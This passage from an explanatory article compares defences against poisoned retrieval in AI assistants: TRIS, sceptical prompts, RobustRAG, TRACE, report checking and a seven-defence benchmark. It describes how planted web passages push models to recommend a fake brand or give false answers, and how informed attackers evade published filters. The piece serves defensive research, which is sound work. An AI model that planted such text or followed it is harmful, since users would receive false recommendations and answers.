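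On the Google questions, the structural check alone cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%, while the grouping check alone cut it to 33%. TRIS therefore relies mainly on the structural check, which recognises one known kind of planted passage.

The filter also needs many passages. When the retriever supplied only five, the attack still succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues explain that grouping so few passages is unreliable. Five planted passages could also fill all five places, leaving no genuine passages to keep. The filter's good results therefore don't apply to an assistant that reads only five passages, as in the kettle example.

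The first two checks add about 12 milliseconds per question. The third adds 16 to 19 seconds if it runs every time, and it relies on what the model learned in training. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it removed nothing, as intended, so it blocked no legitimate updates. But it would also remove nothing about a brand that wasn't in the training data, such as Quellmar.

### Telling the model to be sceptical

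A developer can also warn the model. Luo and Chen added an instruction to distrust unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. With this instruction, the share of answers with the invented brand rose by 10.5 percentage points across the twelve models. It rose by an average of 24 points in the six closed models, which are available only through their developers' services.

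| Closed model | Ordinary instructions | Sceptical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |

The warning lowered the rate by an average of 3 points across the six open models, with the largest drop, 8 points, in Qwen3.5-9B. It did the most harm in some of the categories where models had been most resistant. The rate for phones and PCs rose by 32 points, and skincare was the only category that improved.

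Luo and Chen think the warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have ignored, much as reasoning did in their earlier test. The warning's wording may also have helped the fake brand, which was named on more pages than many of the real ones. A model that judged brands by that count would have favoured it.

Some of the increase may come from Luo and Chen's scoring, which counted a model as fooled whenever its answer named the fake brand, even to reject it. Such rejections were very rare in the main test, but they may be more common when the model is told to be sceptical. If they were, the true increase in recommendations is smaller than 24 points.

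Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result with research agents. They told the agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence supported it, to back important claims with primary or independent sources, and to qualify or omit weakly supported ones. In the DeerFlow agent, adoption of the false conclusions fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested in both studies. The warning left its rate almost unchanged in FORGE (52% and 53%) but reduced it in DeerFlow. A research agent can act on the warning by searching for more evidence, whereas FORGE's models had only the ten saved pages. The false conclusions in the agent study also conflicted with authoritative records, whereas no such record can settle a FORGE question about the five best restaurants in Shenzhen. Finally,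 Zhu and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if the report mentioned the false conclusion only to reject it.

A sceptical prompt is therefore more promising when the model can look things up. Running FORGE's requests with search switched on and counting only real recommendations would test this directly, but nobody has done so.

### Answering from each passage separately

When a generator reads all its passages together, a false one can influence how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system designed to prevent this. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system then combines the answers. If a passage contains nothing relevant, the model should reply "I don't know", and the system can leave that passage out.

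RobustRAG has two ways of combining the answers from separate passages. One extracts keywords from the answers, ranks them, and uses the highest-ranked to write the final answer. The other works token by token. It combines the next-token probabilities from each passage and checks whether the most probable token leads the next most probable by a set margin.

The separation makes a mathematical guarantee possible. In a simplified version with one vote per passage, suppose that at most *k′* passages are false. Let *n₁* be the number of honest passages that support the leading answer, and *n₂* the number that support its closest rival. The false passages can't change the honest votes, so the most they can do is give all *k′* of their own votes to one rival. The leading answer wins whatever they contain if

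n₁ > n₂ + k′

Suppose that four honest reviews recommend the same kettle and a fifth passage recommends Quellmar. Then *n₁* is 4, *n₂* is 0 and *k′* is 1, and the honest answer is certain to win because 4 is greater than 1. This holds however the fifth passage is worded, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

If the four honest reviews each recommend a different kettle, *n₁* and *n₂* are both 1, and the condition fails because 1 is not greater than 2. Every kettle, including Quellmar's, has one vote. A system that requires a majority would recommend nothing, and one that breaks ties at random would recommend Quellmar's one time in five. The original kettle example also ends in a tie, at one vote each, because only the magazine and the forum post recommend a particular kettle.

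A system's certified accuracy is the share of questions it provably answers correctly, within an assumed limit on false passages. According to Xu and colleagues, RobustRAG's certified accuracy is between 69% and 71% on multiple-choice news questions but only 31% to 38% on the open-ended version. RobustRAG may answer more questions correctly in practice, since an answer that can't be certified may still be right. The developer assumes the limit on false passages and usually can't check whether it holds.

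Generating separate answers takes more computing. In tests by Bin Munir and colleagues with 50 retrieved passages, RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. RobustRAG can also fail when no single passage contains the whole answer. For example, if one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to answer where the film's director was born.

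The size of this loss is unclear. In the main TRIS experiment, a simplified version of RobustRAG with a majority rule answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. In a smaller run of 30 questions, it answered 53.3% correctly with the same rule. With a lower threshold, it answered 66.7% correctly, and the attack succeeded only 3.3% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues could not reconcile the two results for the majority rule. They now claim only that TRIS needs far less computing against the common attack, and no longer that it resists attacks better than a well-tuned RobustRAG.

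### What agreement costs a shopper

Luo and Chen tested a similar idea on product recommendations. Their agreement filter lets the model answer as usual, then deletes every brand that too few of the ten pages mention. The table gives averages for all twelve models.

| Pages that must name the brand | Fake brand caught | Real recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

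The jump between three and four pages occurs because the test put the fake brand on exactly three pages. The researchers knew this when they chose four as their main setting, but a developer would not know how many pages were false. Even the setting that caught almost no fakes discarded half of the genuine recommendations.

Their prior filter keeps a brand only if the same model also names it when asked for recommendations without any pages. This caught 95% of the fakes on the six open models but discarded 68% of the real recommendations. It also removes much of the reason for searching, since it would reject any good kettle released after the model was trained.

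If a list contains the fake brand and four real ones, the prior filter keeps an average of 1.3 of the real brands and the agreement filter keeps 1.5. Honest sources often recommend different products, which is why the filters remove real brands and why the four kettle reviews tied. People who ask for five suggestions also want some variety. Agreement is better evidence for questions with one correct answer, such as the boiling point of water at sea level.

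### Checking the finished report

The models behind the research agents could identify planted documents when asked to check them, so Zhu and colleagues also tested a final check of the finished report. A second agent, using the same model, went through the report claim by claim, searched for evidence and revised the text. With this check alone, between 20% and 58% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 60% to 76% with no defence.

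Combining the check with the verification prompt worked best for two of the three models and lowered the rate to 15% for one of them. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57% with the prompt alone, 58% with the check alone and 62% with both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent, which searched the same altered collection, found the planted documents again and accepted them as confirmation. The difference could also be due to chance, since each rate comes from about 100 reports.

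A final check requires a second round of searching, which adds time and cost to every report. Zhu and colleagues measured only how often false conclusions survived, not how many true claims the second agent removed or weakened.

### Tracing an answer to its source

If a false answer gets through, the operator needs to find the passage responsible. RAGForensics starts from a suspect answer and prompts a language model to identify which of the retrieved passages led to it. The operator can then delete that passage so it can't affect other users. This works only after somebody has noticed the error, and the operator can't delete text from the web.

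Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, moved the tracing to before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin to give an answer:

influence of token i = |∇ᵢ ln p(y | x)|

Here *x* is the text, *y* is a stock phrase that introduces an answer, and the gradient ∇ᵢ measures how much a small change to token *i*'s vector would change the probability. TRACE picks out words with a strong influence in several passages, then runs a second test on each. If any words remain, it raises an alarm and lists them. The list often includes the attacker's chosen answer.

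Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they planted five PoisonedRAG passages and retrieved five passages. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks in nearly every test. With Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 for RAGForensics.

A more balanced setting caught 88% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in a thousand involved planted passages, this setting would raise about 130 false alarms for every attack. A stricter setting reduced the false-alarm rate to about 8%.

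TRACE looks for passages that push the model towards the same answer, but clean passages also do this when they agree. The false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 39% on 17 sets of clean passages in which at least three supported the correct answer. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service could not run it.

### Seven defences compared

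*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator and five retrieved passages. Seven of the attacks try to produce a particular false answer, and the others mostly try to make the system refuse to answer. The table averages the published results for the seven false-answer attacks on 100 Google questions.

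| Defence | How it works | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78% | 14% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 79% | 12% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that is hard to predict | 78% | 14% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually long embedding vectors | 78% | 14% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model writes from memory | 52% | 40% |
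| InstructRAG | Has the model explain its answer and judge whether the passages help | 50% | 45% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 27% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Filters groups of similar passages, then combines the rest with memory | 4% | 71% |

Without an attack, the undefended system answered 82% of these questions correctly. Three of the seven defences made almost no difference. The norm filter had little to detect because this retriever used cosine similarity, which does not favour passages with longer vectors.

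RobustRAG prevented many false answers but did not always replace them with correct ones. Its guarantee could hardly apply because most of the Google questions had only one retrieved passage that supported the correct answer, while the attacks usually planted several poisoned ones.

TrustRAG was the only defence that kept false answers rare, but its filter often removed all five passages even when none was false, leaving the model to answer from memory. In most of the benchmark's tests, its accuracy was more than 20 points below that of an undefended system that was not under attack. Memory is often good enough for well-known facts, which may be why TrustRAG lost less accuracy on the Google questions. Memory would be much less useful for questions about a company's internal documents or yesterday's news.

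Adding correct passages to the collection gave some of the best protection. When Zhang and colleagues added five per question, the standard PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. But GPT-4o-mini wrote these passages for the exact test questions, and each began with the question itself, so the retriever was very likely to select them. A developer could do this for common questions with known answers, but not for every question a user might ask.

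Another option is to search less often. FLARE drafts an answer from memory and retrieves passages only if the model seems unsure. In the benchmark, it was highly resistant to planted text because it often retrieved no passages. However, a model that is confident but out of date won't retrieve the correction.

GPT-4o-mini is no longer a current model. Newer models are trained to give some instructions priority over others, which may help them resist the two attacks in the benchmark that use embedded instructions. The defences could therefore rank differently today.

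### Tests against known attacks

A defence can look better than it is if researchers test it only on the attacks they designed it to stop. They can tune its thresholds to catch those attacks, but a real attacker can study a published defence and change the planted text to evade it.

In the TRIS experiments, Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the filter was built but not its exact settings. On the Google questions, this attacker succeeded 45% of the time with no filter and 32% with the first two checks, a reduction of 29%. The same checks had cut the success rate of the standard attacker, who didn't know about them, from 67% to 3%, a reduction of about 96%. Running the third check on every question lowered the informed attacker's success rate to 15% but took the extra 16 to 19 seconds. They did not test attackers with fuller knowledge of the system.

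Few defences have been tested even this much, according to a survey by Xu and colleagues of work up to April 2026. RobustRAG is one exception, because its guarantee holds for any text as long as the number of false passages stays within the limit. The survey also found that 54 of 56 defence studies were designed for targets fixed in advance, such as a known list of questions, whereas a real service has to protect questions that nobody has anticipated.

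Most of the defences studied also act at a late stage. Of the 64 attack studies in the survey, 42 begin by planting text in the collection, but only four of the 56 defence studies mainly work on the collection itself, for example by controlling what enters it or by tracing and removing bad passages. A company can check who submitted a document before adding it to its own files, and this check can work even when the text looks natural. An assistant that searches the open web cannot control what people publish.
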